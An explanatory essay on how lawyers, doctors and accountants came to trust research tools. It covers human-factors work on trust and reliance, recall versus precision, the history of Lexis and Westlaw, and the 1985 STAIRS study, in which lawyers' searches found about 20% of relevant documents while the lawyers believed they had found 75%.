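# How lawyers, doctors and accountants learned how far to trust new research technology

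## How experts judge a research tool, and what they cannot see

Lawyers, doctors and accountants work largely from records that other people made. A lawyer looks for earlier court decisions relevant to a client's dispute, a doctor for published studies of a treatment, and an auditor for the documents behind a company's accounts. Since the 1960s, all three professions have handed parts of this work to computers. The early programs matched words and added columns of figures. The newest are language models, which generate text from patterns in very large amounts of text. Lawyers now use them to find cases and draft arguments.

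Lawyers, doctors and accountants rarely build the tools they use, and few have the time or training to test one. They judge a tool by how it behaves in daily work and by what colleagues, courts and salespeople tell them. Researchers in two fields have studied how well these judgments match what the tools do. Human factors researchers study how people work alongside machines, and information scientists study how people organize and find documents.

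### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and drivers, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, a distinction that everyday speech blurs. A person trusts a research tool when they believe it will do its job well enough to depend on. They rely on it when they act on its output, whether or not they trust it.

Trust and reliance can occur separately. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI, describes the reverse case, in which people rely on a system they trust little or not at all. A trainee whose firm subscribes to only one database is probably in that position. So a survey in which most doctors say they trust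 a program doesn't show what they do when its answer differs from theirs.

People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse" in 1997, or neglect it, which they called "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Users of a research tool over-rely on it when they accept output they should have rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject output they should have accepted. Calibrated reliance means avoiding both errors.

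Knowing a program's overall accuracy is not enough to meet that last standard. Suppose a program checks 100 legal citations and gets 90 right. A lawyer who accepts every answer makes ten mistakes, all from over-reliance. A second lawyer knows the program is 90% accurate, so he accepts 90% of its answers, chosen at random. On average, he accepts nine of the ten wrong answers and rejects nine of the 90 right ones, making 18 mistakes. Knowing *which* answers to doubt would help. Lee and See call part of this "specificity", meaning that trust follows the abilities of a particular function at a particular moment instead of the system as a whole.

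People learn how far to trust a tool mostly by using it and watching what happens. Lee and See describe a loop in which people who distrust a system avoid it, and so learn little that could change their minds. People who trust it use it more and watch it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In several of the experiments they review, people who had to monitor a very reliable system while doing other tasks missed many of its failures, while people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Experimenters found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rarer faults.

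Checking takes time, and Lee and See cite the argument that a person who checks a good system only now and then may be sensibly balancing that time against the chance of a failure. But this requires some idea of how often the system fails, which is unknown for much research work.

### Recall and precision

Information scientists usually score a search with two fractions:

Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

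Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Take an invented case. A collection holds 500 documents relevant to a lawsuit. A search returns 125 documents, of which 100 are relevant. Precision is 100 ÷ 125, or 80%. Recall is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. The lawyer who reads the results can work out the precision, because all 125 documents are on the desk. Nothing on the desk gives the recall. To calculate it the lawyer would need to know that the collection holds 500 relevant documents, and finding them was the purpose of the search. (The figure is not far-fetched: an experiment with real lawyers in the 1980s measured recall at about 20%.)

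The problem gets worse if the lawyer refines the search based on the documents it returns. Suppose a narrower query returns only 50 documents, all relevant. Precision rises to 100% while recall drops to 10%. The second search looks better because the lawyer can't see the relevant documents it missed. A user can therefore grow more confident in a tool, for seemingly good reasons, while finding fewer relevant documents with it.

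A casual check does not help much either. Suppose the whole collection has 10,000 documents. The first search left out 9,875 of them, of which 400, or about one in 25, are relevant. A lawyer who pulls 20 of the left-out documents at random has a 44% chance of seeing nothing relevant, and even finding one relevant document might seem reassuring. A useful check needs a larger random sample, called a validation sample. If 40 of 1,000 sampled documents are relevant, then about 4% of the left-out documents are relevant, or roughly 395. The search found 100 relevant documents, so its estimated recall is 100 ÷ 495, again about 20%. A validation sample costs far less than reading everything, but somebody has to decide to pay for it when nothing seems wrong.

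Patrick Wilson, a philosopher and librarian at Berkeley who died in 2003, doubted that low recall usually matters. According to White's survey of his work, *Patrick Wilson* (2019), he thought that most researchers have too much relevant material and would gain more from a tool that separated the indispensable documents from the dispensable ones. His objection is fair when documents repeat one another. A doctor who finds one good review of a treatment may lose nothing by missing ten weaker ones. The objection is much weaker for a lawyer who must hand every relevant document to the other side, or whose argument fails if one particular decision turns up. If that decision is no easier to find than the rest, a search with 20% recall has an 80% chance of missing it.

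Wilson more strongly criticized another measure, user satisfaction. He argued that users can feel satisfied even when their needs haven't been met. His evidence came from libraries before the web. Reference librarians usually stopped looking once they had an apparent answer, and independent checks quite often found errors that neither the librarian nor the customer had suspected.

### When errors come to light

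People can recognize an irrelevant document when they read it in a list of results, and a false alarm once they have looked into it. They won't notice a relevant document that a search missed, or a wrong formula that produces a believable total, unless they check for such errors. Other errors become apparent without a check, but late. A tumor that a radiologist and a computer both missed may show up at the next examination, a year or more later, and an invented asset may stay in a company's books until the company runs out of cash. By then the user has had years of apparently good service on which to base an opinion of the tool.

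These differences in timing push reliance in opposite directions. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is. In an invented example, an alarm catches 90% of problems and goes off wrongly in 10% of sound cases. Among 1,000 cases, ten have the problem. The alarm catches nine of them and also goes off in 99 of the 990 sound cases, so its user gets eleven false alarms for every true one. Many users would start ignoring the alarm, even though it catches 90% of problems. Users of a tool that raises few false alarms but misses most problems have no comparable reason to complain.

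Laboratory research on trust applies only partly to research tools. Lee and See report that trust falls after faults and recovers slowly, and that a small, unpredictable fault can damage it more than a large, constant one. Most of the experiments behind such findings used simplified simulations of systems such as plants and vehicles, where a fault tends to have effects that the operator can notice. Lee and See also note that people can observe a system that gathers information even when they are not relying on it, because they can compare its cues with the raw data. This is practical for a screen with a few targets, but nobody reads 10,000 documents to make the comparison, even though the documents are available in principle.

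### How the professions vouched for information before computers

American lawyers found cases through printed digests, which sorted points of law by subject, and checked them in citators, which listed later decisions that mentioned a case. Berring (1994), in *Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe*, describes how the West Publishing Company came to dominate this work in the late nineteenth century. Its founder, a salesman named John West, chose to publish every available decision, where earlier publishers had printed a selection. No one could remember so many cases, so West also sold a digest in which editors assigned each point of law a topic and a "key number". To confirm that a case was still good law, lawyers then used Shepard's, the leading citator.

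Doctors had *Index Medicus*, a guide to journal articles that the army surgeon John Shaw Billings started in 1879 and the US National Library of Medicine later published. Indexers covered selected journals and gave each article subject headings. They did not grade the articles, so doctors depended on the journal's editors and reviewers, and on colleagues, for an opinion of a study's quality.

Auditors checked a company's books by following its paper records. A sale left an order, a delivery note and an invoice, and clerks copied the amount into a journal and then a ledger. An auditor could work back from a ledger entry to the invoice to test whether the recorded sale took place, or forward from a delivery note to the ledger to test whether the books were complete. These tests correspond roughly to precision and recall. Long before computers, auditors understood that working back from the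 ledger would never reveal a transaction that nobody had entered.

None of these paper systems was neutral or complete, though long use made them look that way. West's editors split new subjects such as civil rights law among existing headings. A lawyer who looked under only one of those headings would miss cases, with nothing on the page to show that they were missing. Berring (2000), in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts*, argues that lawyers trained on the digest stopped seeing its categories as anyone's decision and took them for the structure of the law itself. He borrows an explanation from two scholars of classification, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote of good systems that "the easier they are to use, the harder they are to see." Professionals who moved to electronic tools were not giving up tested ones, because they had seldom measured the recall of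 the paper tools either.

### Cognitive authority

The digest had acquired cognitive authority, the standing of a source that people believe without checking it. The term comes from Wilson's book *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), which defined it as influence on one's thoughts "that one would consciously recognize as proper" (as described in Blechinger, 2023, *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*). It differs from expertise because a person can be an expert without anyone knowing it, but has authority only if someone else recognizes it. Authority also comes in degrees, and a source may deserve belief on one subject but not on another.

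Wilson wrote about people, but librarians have applied the idea to institutions and collections. Callister and Neacsu (2021), in *An Ecological and Holistic Analysis of the Epistemic Value of Law Libraries*, argue that libraries established which works readers should trust by choosing which books to buy and where to classify them. On this account, a lawyer who took a volume from the shelf was relying on earlier judgments, most of them made by strangers.

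The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without holding the evidence for it, provided there is good reason to think that someone else holds it. A layman who defers to an expert may be more rational than one who insists on thinking everything through alone. For a research tool, Hardwig's condition requires that somebody has found out how well the tool works, and that the user has reason to think so.

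The usual grounds for granting authority do not guarantee this. Wilson's list includes reputation, performance (striking results suggest knowledge) and plausibility (the views seem convincing in themselves). A search with 80% precision and 20% recall does well on the last two, since the user sees a list of plausible, mostly relevant documents. It will also gain a good reputation if enough satisfied users talk to one another. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the participants could observe the alarms themselves.

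### What historical cases can show

The nine cases below range from the first legal databases to generative AI in the courts, and include medical literature searching, mammography, auditing and spreadsheets. In each case, professionals who were responsible for the result gave a computer part of their searching, reading or checking. There is some record of how far they trusted or relied on it, and a measurement or public failure later showed what the tool or its users had got wrong.

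The drawback of that choice is that well-known failures are over-represented in the historical record. Frauds lead to indictments and fabricated citations lead to judges' orders, while a database that works adequately for thirty years attracts little notice. Suppose ten of 100 tools failed badly. If writers describe eight of the failures and only nine of the 90 successes, nearly half of the 17 tools in the literature will be failures. Failures that nobody detected are missing from the record, which biases it in the other direction. No one can say how large either bias is, so a set of historical cases can't provide a reliable failure rate.

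Such cases are better evidence of what can happen, and how. Where investigators recorded both what users believed about a tool and what it did, the gap between the two was real for those users and that tool, even if they were unusual. If similar gaps appear in law, medicine and accounting, which differ in training, penalties and software, the habits of one profession are unlikely to fully explain them. The numbers don't generalize well, however. Recall measured on a 1980s search system, for example, is little help in estimating the recall of a 2026 system built on a language model.

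Remedies are the hardest thing to judge from history. After a scandal, a profession may write a new rule, buy better software and become more careful all at once. If errors then fall, it is impossible to tell from the history alone how much each change helped. Measuring that requires experiments that change only one thing and compare the results.

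## How lawyers came to rely on Lexis and Westlaw

American lawyers were among the first people to search ordinary prose by computer. Slaw's *The History of Computer-Assisted Legal Research* (2009) traces the idea to a 1946 article in which Louis Kelso imagined machines sparing lawyers from "plodding from library to library". John Horty, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, built the first working system at the end of the 1950s. He was compiling a manual of Pennsylvania's health laws, and the indexes to the state's statutes were too poor for him to find them all.

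### Searching statutes by their words

According to Tapper (1974), in *Legal Information Retrieval by Computer*, Horty's team instead copied the full text of the statutes into a computer and had it build a concordance, an alphabetical list of words with every place each one occurs. The team could then ask for every section that contained "health" or a related phrase. Stewart (1976), in *Computerized Research in the Law*, a guide for state attorneys general, reports that Pennsylvania's statutes ran to 6.2 million words, but without 112 common words such as "the", the list had only 23,979 entries.

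The same system helped the state legislature, which had voted to replace "retarded child" with "exceptional child" throughout its laws. Each amendment had to identify the exact passage it changed. According to Bing's *Let There Be LITE* (2010), Horty hired two successive groups of students to read the statutes and mark the phrase, and found both groups' work poor. The computer then found the passages. A word search suited this job unusually well because the legislators wanted to change words. Lawyers more often want decisions about an idea, which judges can express in many ways.

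Horty presented his system at an American Bar Association conference in 1960, and in 1963 Air Force lawyers in Denver opened a search service that used his methods. Users sent in a question, and staff entered it into the computer on punched cards and mailed back a printout. Users who had chosen the wrong word had to repeat the process.

### Lexis and Westlaw

The Ohio State Bar Association began studying legal search systems in 1964 and found none that satisfied it. In 1965 two of its members, James Preston and William Harrington, described the service they wanted as "non-indexed, full text, online, interactive" (Dewey B Strategic, 2014). "Non-indexed" meant that no editor would sort the cases first, and "interactive" meant that a lawyer could see the results at once and change the question. The association set up a nonprofit company, which hired Data Corporation of Dayton to adapt software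 it had written for searching Air Force reconnaissance documents. Mead, a paper manufacturer, then bought Data Corporation and in 1970 moved the legal work into a subsidiary, Mead Data Central. A few Ohio lawyers had been trying the system since 1969.

The commercial version, Lexis, went on sale in 1973. It contained the statutes and cases of two states, the United States Code, some federal decisions and a tax library from the accountants' institute, according to Above the Law's *What It Takes To Build An Online Legal Research Tool* (2022). Another Above the Law article gives the states as Ohio and New York and the launch date as April 2. Three years later the service covered five states, some much further back than others. Stewart's list shows Ohio Supreme Court decisions going back to 1821, Missouri's to 1957 and Texas's only to July 1971. Federal trial court decisions began in 1970.

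Lexis threatened West's digest, so West launched Westlaw in 1975. At first Westlaw held only headnotes, the short summaries that West's editors wrote for each point of law in a case. West expected searches of these summaries to work better than searches of whole opinions. Bing calls this expectation "contrary to known facts", since leaving out the opinions was bound to make searches miss more relevant cases, even if they returned a smaller share of irrelevant ones. Suppose a judge describes a collision with a bicycle, and the editor's headnote mentions only "contributory negligence". A lawyer who types "bicycle" won't find the case. Lawyers also couldn't read parts of an opinion on Westlaw to judge whether it was useful. West added the full text of opinions in 1978.

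Mead designed its red terminal for a partner's desk, with keys marked in plain words such as "next case". But Bing believes that most lawyers of the 1970s used a terminal in the firm's library, noted which cases looked promising and read them in the printed volumes. He credits the success of Lexis in that decade to this combination of computer searching and reading in print. Reading the cases in a source they already trusted also helped lawyers weed out irrelevant ones, though it didn't protect them against missing relevant ones.

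### One question, two searches

Suppose a New York lawyer in 1976 has a client in jail who cannot pay his bail. The lawyer wants to argue that the bail is too high by bringing a habeas corpus action, which asks a court to review a detention.

A lawyer using West's digest has to start by classifying the problem. A problem about excessive bail, for example, could fall under bail, habeas corpus or the constitutional ban on excessive bail. The system has more than 400 topics and about 100,000 key numbers (Foster and Kennedy, *Technological Developments in Legal Research*, 2000), so the lawyer reads down an outline until a heading fits. Under that heading are one-paragraph case summaries, which West's editors placed there after reading the cases. An editor who understood that a case was about excessive bail could file it under that heading whatever words the judge had used.

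A lawyer searches Lexis by typing words. In Stewart's example, "habeas corpus" brought up 1,638 New York cases, and adding "bail" cut them to 67. Stewart then required "excessive" or "unreasonable" to appear within five words of "bail", which left eight, and the first seemed to be exactly on point.

The search took three steps and required no knowledge of West's outline. But the last step discarded 59 cases, and the screen didn't show why. Some presumably had nothing to do with the amount of bail. Others may have been useful. For example, a judge might have written that "bail of $50,000 is far more than this defendant can pay" and used neither of the required words. The second step would already have removed any case in which the judge wrote "bond" instead of "bail" throughout. The lawyer could have reduced this risk by adding synonyms with "or", but would then have had more irrelevant cases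 to read.

Lawyers could miss cases in the digest too. Stewart points out that an editor gives each case only a few entries and sometimes files a case in the wrong place, where few lawyers will look for it. Even careful editors can disagree about where a case belongs. A case about whether someone received enough in return for a promise might be under contracts, sales of property or settlements of injury claims. The digest was also hard to search by fact. Out of the Jungle (2005), a law librarians' blog, relays the law librarian Barbara Bintliff's argument that most online queries start from the facts of a dispute, while a digest search requires some legal analysis first. A lawyer who does not yet know which legal rule matters can still search online for a word from the facts, such as "bicycle".

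The American Bar Foundation, a research institute, published a long analysis of Lexis the same year. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* (1976) starts from the observation that judges "unwittingly serve as the indexers" of a full-text system, because the words they choose determine which searches will find a case. One of its examples is a search of New York decisions for collisions between cars and bicycles. A query for car accidents returned 4,352 cases, and adding "bicyclist" cut them to four. Adding "bicycle" and "tricycle" as alternatives raised the number to 60. A lawyer who had stopped at four would have had no sign that the search had missed 56 others, though not all of them would have been useful.

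The analysis also reprints a warning that the Air Force service sent its users in 1971. In a court-martial, someone had searched for cases mentioning "black light" or "mineral light" and found none, missing seven relevant cases that referred to "ultra violet light" and fluorescent powder. According to a 1972 Canadian government study that the analysis also quotes, users could depend completely on the computer to find the words they typed, but not to find everything relevant to their topic. The analysis proposed attaching index terms to the full text, as the Justice Department's own system already did with West's key numbers.

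### Why lawyers held back

Early promoters were enthusiastic. In *The Computers Are Coming!*, Ward (1972) told Colorado lawyers that they could now ask a computer questions in their own language and get answers in minutes. But two years later, Tapper found that lawyers had been slow to adopt the system, even in Ohio, where it had been available longest. *Computer-Assisted Legal Research* counted close to 200 subscribers in 1976.

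Thin coverage and cost were both sound reasons to hesitate. A Texas lawyer who found nothing in five years of cases had learned very little. Stewart lists Lexis at $77 to $112 an hour at busy times and $48 at quiet ones, with a surcharge of $195 an hour for the time the central computer spent searching. Firms paid $2,550 to install the first terminal and about $500 a month to rent it. On the plan with no minimum, ten hours a month at busy times cost $1,620 before the surcharge. Some of the founders had hoped that computers would help small firms compete with large ones, but Foster and Kennedy report that only larger firms used them at these prices.

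Tapper suspected that lawyers also disliked the work of searching. They had to type, which most of them left to secretaries, and to phrase their questions in a rigid logic of "and", "or" and "not". The system suggested no synonyms. Tapper also complained that the field had no agreed way of testing how well a system worked, and that apparently nobody had run a controlled test of how much time and money searches took.

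Lawyers also wondered whether a judge would accept research from a screen. Berring recalls an early debate over whether anyone could reliably cite a text that did not exist on paper, and notes that the standard citation manual omitted the online services for several editions. *Of Publication and Precedent* (Brenner, 1990) describes courts that released "unpublished" opinions to Lexis and Westlaw while limiting their use as precedent, so lawyers could find and read decisions that they might not be allowed to cite.

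### Demonstrations, house rules and free passwords

In *Lessons for AI from the Early Days of Digital Legal Research* (Newell and Newell, 2025), an interview in *The Bencher*, a magazine for judges and lawyers, two Delaware lawyers describe how firms got past these doubts. One of them, Richard Herrmann, recalls defending a case about a 15-year-old boy who was badly hurt diving into an above-ground swimming pool. Herrmann had searched West's key numbers for decisions on assumption of risk, the defense that an injured person knowingly accepted a danger, and found nothing. A Lexis saleswoman demonstrating the service at his firm asked for something to look up. He gave her the type of pool, the words "injury" or "accident", and the Delaware courts. She found a federal appeals decision on the same defense and the same kind of pool, and the firm signed up that day.

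The demonstration was persuasive, but it was a weak test because Herrmann had searched the digest for a legal concept and Lexis for a physical object with a distinctive name, the kind of thing a word search finds best. The find was still real, and very useful to a busy lawyer with a client to defend.

Kevin Brady, the other lawyer, remembers firms worrying about accuracy, completeness and how judges would react. The firms wrote guidelines on when to check results against printed sources. Herrmann's firm had no written policy, but he says that good practice then was to treat manual research as primary and electronic research as secondary. Both lawyers favored the technology and were recalling events from decades earlier, and Brady was still a student when it first appeared. Their accounts fit Bing's description of terminals surrounded by books, but they don't show how often anyone followed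 the rules. Herrmann's main regret is about training. When his firm gave the same problem to associates and to Lexis and Westlaw trainers, the associates spent hundreds of dollars more, perhaps thousands.

Large firms subscribed first. Bing reports that by the end of the 1970s Lexis claimed every American firm with more than 100 partners as a customer. The vendors then sought out law students. By the early 1990s, Berring writes, both companies were giving every student at an accredited law school a free password that worked at any hour, including from home by modem. They supplied equipment, trainers and telephone help at a loss. In 1992 Lexis spent $600,000 on paper and ink alone for law schools.

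For many students, the vendors' training was the only research instruction they had in common. Berring's school let the companies' representatives teach first-year students, on the theory that each would make the best case for its product. The University of Southern California kept the representatives out because it considered them biased. Either way, students never saw the bills for the service they learned on. Lee and See observed that people who trust a system use it more, and so come to trust it more. That effect would be unusually strong here, because the vendors had removed the cost that might have made students stop and compare.

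Lawyers no longer had to walk to the library once they could do research at their desks. Publishers began selling law on CD-ROM in the late 1980s, and Lexis and Westlaw moved to the web in the 1990s. By 2000, according to Foster and Kennedy, Lexis and its news service Nexis had 2.1 million subscribers worldwide and 11,400 databases. Law firms were offering their printed sets to anyone who would pay for shipping. This ended the practice of finding a case in the database and confirming it in the library.

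### From West's editors to the search box

Berring argues that this change moved authority as well as text. Lawyers had long taken West's categories for granted, but a lawyer at a terminal does the indexing, sorting the cases anew with each query. In 1974 Jerome Rubin, the president of Mead Data Central, had presented this as an advantage because no third party's judgment stood between the researcher and the law.

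In his later article, Berring describes students who arrive at law school already accustomed to internet search engines. They find West's categories irrelevant more than they reject them, and the search engine's algorithm now determines what they see. A lawyer who writes a query with "and" and "or" can say exactly why a case appeared, because its words match the query. But a program that ranks cases or adds synonyms follows rules that the lawyer did not choose and usually can't inspect. Tapper had already described ranking by word frequency in 1974, and wanted a scientific study of whether it worked for law.

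Berring draws on history and his experience as a teacher and librarian, and he qualifies his own argument. He writes that word searching began as only a "crack" in the old system, because judges still thought in the old categories and a good searcher had to know how judges expressed themselves. Westlaw also kept the key numbers and made them searchable. *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts Versus the Facts of Empirical Research* (Custer, 2010) surveyed practicing lawyers and law professors and concluded that the digest was still somewhat viable. Many lawyers kept using the editors' work even after the editors lost their monopoly.

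Databases also had their own categories, which were as easy to overlook as West's. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty for raping a child, partly because so few American jurisdictions allowed it. Neither the Court nor the lawyers had noticed that Congress had authorized that penalty in military law two years earlier. A database labeled "All Federal Cases" did not include military cases, so a researcher who took "all" literally would have had no reason to look elsewhere. The label may have had nothing to do with the mistake, however, since the provision was in a statute.

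In a study described in *Another Nail in the Coffin* (Out of the Jungle, 2005), law librarian Lee Peoples compared students' preferences with their results. Librarians had long taught that the printed digest was best for finding legal rules and electronic search for finding unusual facts. Peoples trained the students in his advanced research course and had them answer both kinds of question with the digest, with a word search and with KeySearch, a Westlaw tool organized by topic. Contrary to this teaching, students did slightly better on fact questions with the digest, and better on rule questions with the word search.

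The students rated the digest's effectiveness very low both before and after the exercises, and 69% found it cumbersome. They still preferred electronic search after Peoples told them how well they had done with the digest. Slaw's *Full-Text Versus Digest Searching* presents the study as support for the suspicion that many students go directly to full-text search and overlook the digest, but the experiment required students to use both. Their preference could be rational, since a much quicker tool may be worth choosing even if it is slightly less successful on some questions. However, the students all came from one course, and the differences on fact questions were small.

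### A duty to use the tools

Some lawyers were calling computer research unavoidable before most of the profession had tried it. Stewart describes a workshop, sponsored by the American Bar Association, where people from courts, law firms, libraries and publishers agreed that it was a supplement to other methods but "must not and cannot be bypassed". A year later, Ebersole's *Emergence of Computer-Assisted Research as an Established Legal Tool* (1977) already treated it as a settled part of the profession.

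The legal duty grew out of an older duty to do adequate research by whatever means lawyers normally used. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 malpractice verdict against a divorce lawyer who had failed to research his client's claim to a share of her husband's retirement benefits. The court held that lawyers must find the rules that "standard research techniques" would readily turn up. The case was about library work, but that wording allowed the standard to change with lawyers' habits. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of 1983, which most states have adopted in some form, likewise require "thoroughness and preparation" without naming a research tool.

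By the 1990s judges were taking the databases for granted. In *Gosnell v. Rentokil* (1997), a federal judge in Chicago called it inexcusable not to check routinely whether cited cases were still good law, and said Westlaw and Lexis had made checking much simpler. The citators they offered did contain errors. In 2012 the American Bar Association added to its comment on competence that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The comment does not require lawyers to subscribe to a particular service, but a lawyer who looked only in books and missed a decision that a simple search would have found could no longer expect much sympathy.

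Professional custom can establish whether a lawyer had a duty to search, but it can't show how much of the relevant material a search finds. Lawyers had taken up computer research because of successful demonstrations, free passwords and convenience. The best-known measurement of recall (the share of relevant documents a search retrieves) in a large legal collection was made on an IBM system and appeared only in 1985, when the biggest firms had been paying for Lexis for years.

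## The STAIRS experiment: lawyers who thought they had found most of the documents

IBM's STAIRS, short for Storage and Information Retrieval System, searched the full text of documents much as Lexis did. An IBM speaker presented it to lawyers alongside Lexis at an American Bar Association conference, according to *An Early History of Westlaw* (Voedisch, 2015). One of its intended uses was to search the evidence in large lawsuits, which could run to hundreds of thousands of pages of letters, memos and minutes.

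The information scientists Blair and Maron published the best-known test of STAIRS in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They used documents from a lawsuit that a confidentiality agreement kept them from naming. Bauman, in *Text retrieval* (1994), an article based partly on an interview with Blair, identifies the case as the litigation over BART, the San Francisco area's automated rail system. One of the trains had failed to stop at Fremont, the end of the line, and had run through the station into the parking lot. Blair was working at the time for Bechtel, one of the contractors.

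The city was suing for $237 million over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance, according to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996). The city settled out of court before the test began. Blair writes that it did so partly because the defense had convinced it that the defense had better control of the evidence. So STAIRS had helped to win a good settlement before anyone outside IBM had measured what share of the relevant documents it found. IBM said its internal studies showed recall of 80 to 90%.

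### Searching until the lawyer was satisfied

Although the suit was over, Blair and Maron tried to reproduce how lawyers would have worked before a trial. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries and sent the lawyer paper copies of what they found. The lawyer marked every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and decided whether to continue the search. The lawyers and paralegals could talk as often as they liked. Every request needed several revisions, and many needed ten or more.

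A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the result was satisfactory. The lawyers themselves had set the standard at 75% or more of the relevant documents for each request, and all of the vital ones. By signing, a lawyer was estimating that the search had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Few studies of any research tool record both the user's belief about recall and the measured recall for the same search.

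Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, was easy to calculate from the lawyers' marks. For recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. Most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents in the whole collection, or at most half a percent, so a random sample of 200 documents would contain about one of them. When they tried sampling the whole collection, they found no relevant documents.

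Blair and Maron looked instead where missed documents were most likely to be. Suppose the lawyer's query required four words. A document with only one, two or three of them would not appear in the results, but it might well be about the same thing. Four words give 14 such combinations, and no document falls into more than one of them. Blair and Maron drew random samples from groups like these, including some they built with synonyms, and sent them to the lawyers as if they were ordinary search results, so the lawyers did not know which documents came from the samples.

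Apart from sampling error, this method gives only an upper limit on recall, because it doesn't count relevant documents outside the neighboring groups it samples. Say a search found 30 relevant documents, and the samples suggest that the neighboring groups hold another 120. Estimated recall is then 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. If the rest of the collection holds 50 more relevant documents, the true recall is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

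### One search in forty

Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% that the lawyers believed they had reached every time. In nine searches, every document retrieved was relevant, but those searches found only 2.8% to 18.9% of the relevant documents.

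The lawyers did somewhat better on the vital documents, the ones they cared about most, but still fell short of the 100% they had asked for. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reports that the searches found 48.2% of the vital documents on average. That average excludes 13 requests for which neither the results nor the samples contained a vital document. If each of those requests had at least one vital document somewhere, the average drops to 32.6%.

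Blair and Maron also tested whether lawyers would find more of the documents than paralegals if they ran the searches themselves. They picked five finished requests at random and had the lawyers search again. The lawyers' recall averaged 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals. The difference was not statistically significant, though five requests are too few to rule out a real advantage. Even a real advantage would not have brought the lawyers near 75%, since the best of their searches reached only 26.4%.

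Some features of the test may have lowered recall. The suit was over and the lawyers had other cases, so they may have stopped sooner than they would have with a trial ahead. But that doesn't explain why they stated in writing that they had enough. Editors had also entered only selected parts of the documents, a little over 100,000 of the 350,000 pages, while the lawyers judged paper copies of the originals. A document could therefore be relevant because of a page that was not in the system. However, Blair and Maron also used STAIRS to find the missed documents, so a better query could have found those.

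### "The unfortunate incident"

In one request, the lawyers asked for everything about the Fremont accident. The paralegals searched for words like "accident", "train" and "Fremont". People who were angry about the accident had used those words, but people who might be blamed for it called it "the unfortunate incident" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there, and mentioned neither the accident nor the station. Other relevant documents discussed only the technical causes or were written before the accident.

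Equipment names were just as unreliable. The lawyers wanted documents about "trap correction", but Blair and Maron found that some writers called it "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". Its inventor, Coxwell, called it the "Roman circle method", and it was known as the "air truck" in a city where engineers had tested it. Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

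STAIRS had a list of synonyms, which an engineer had spent 18 months building at a cost of about $150,000. The list did not produce a single relevant document that ordinary searches had missed. The engineer had linked terms that engineers use, such as "girders" and "beams". The lawyers were investigating a claim that a contractor had ordered too much steel, and they searched for "steel quantity", a phrase engineers didn't use. The documents they needed were bills of materials, which simply listed the girders and beams. STAIRS could also rank its results by five formulas based on word counts, but Blair found no significant relation between any of the rankings and the lawyers' own ratings.

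The searchers couldn't keep adding alternative search words, because the collection was too large and every document in it had something to do with the lawsuit. A single common word could bring up more than 10,000 documents. To get a list short enough to read, the searchers added further required words with "and", and each one removed relevant documents along with irrelevant ones.

Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with invented probabilities. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a certain word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If the probabilities for a second word are 50% and 60%, the chance of both is 30%. A query that requires both words then has a 0.42 × 0.30, or about 13%, chance of finding a relevant document. If a query requires five words and all ten probabilities are 70%, the chance is under 3%.

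Real searches did better than this calculation suggests because the searchers ran many queries for each request. The calculation also treats the words as independent, although words about one subject tend to occur together. Still, it fits Blair's later report that most of the missed documents the researchers found were in the neighboring groups. Those documents contained some but not all of the words in the lawyers' queries. In many cases, the searchers had probably thought of a right word but missed the document because they also required words it didn't contain.

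### Why the lawyers did not notice

These lawyers should have been able to tell when their searches missed documents. They had worked on the case from the beginning, and Blair later wrote that the two lawyers and two paralegals had chosen the documents for the collection themselves, over about a year. They had therefore already seen the documents that their searches missed.

Blair's explanation is that people remember the gist of a document much better than its wording, and STAIRS could search only by wording. The lawyers reliably recognized a relevant document when they read it. When Blair and Maron sent them the same documents again weeks later, the lawyers never changed a verdict from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. Sometimes a lawyer said there ought to be more documents than the search had found. The search then always continued until the lawyer was convinced that it had found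 enough.

The lawyers do not seem to have mistaken precision for recall, or to have been satisfied just because nearly everything they read was useful. Blair and Maron found that searches the lawyers accepted at the first attempt had an average precision of 85%, not significantly above the average for all searches. The lawyers also sometimes asked for more when every document in the first batch was relevant. So they knew that a search could return only relevant documents and still miss others, but they had no way to tell how many it had missed.

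Blair later found a better description of this mistake in a 1960 article by the information scientist Don Swanson, who called it the "fallacy of abundance". Finding a lot of material on a subject makes it seem that there is little left to find.

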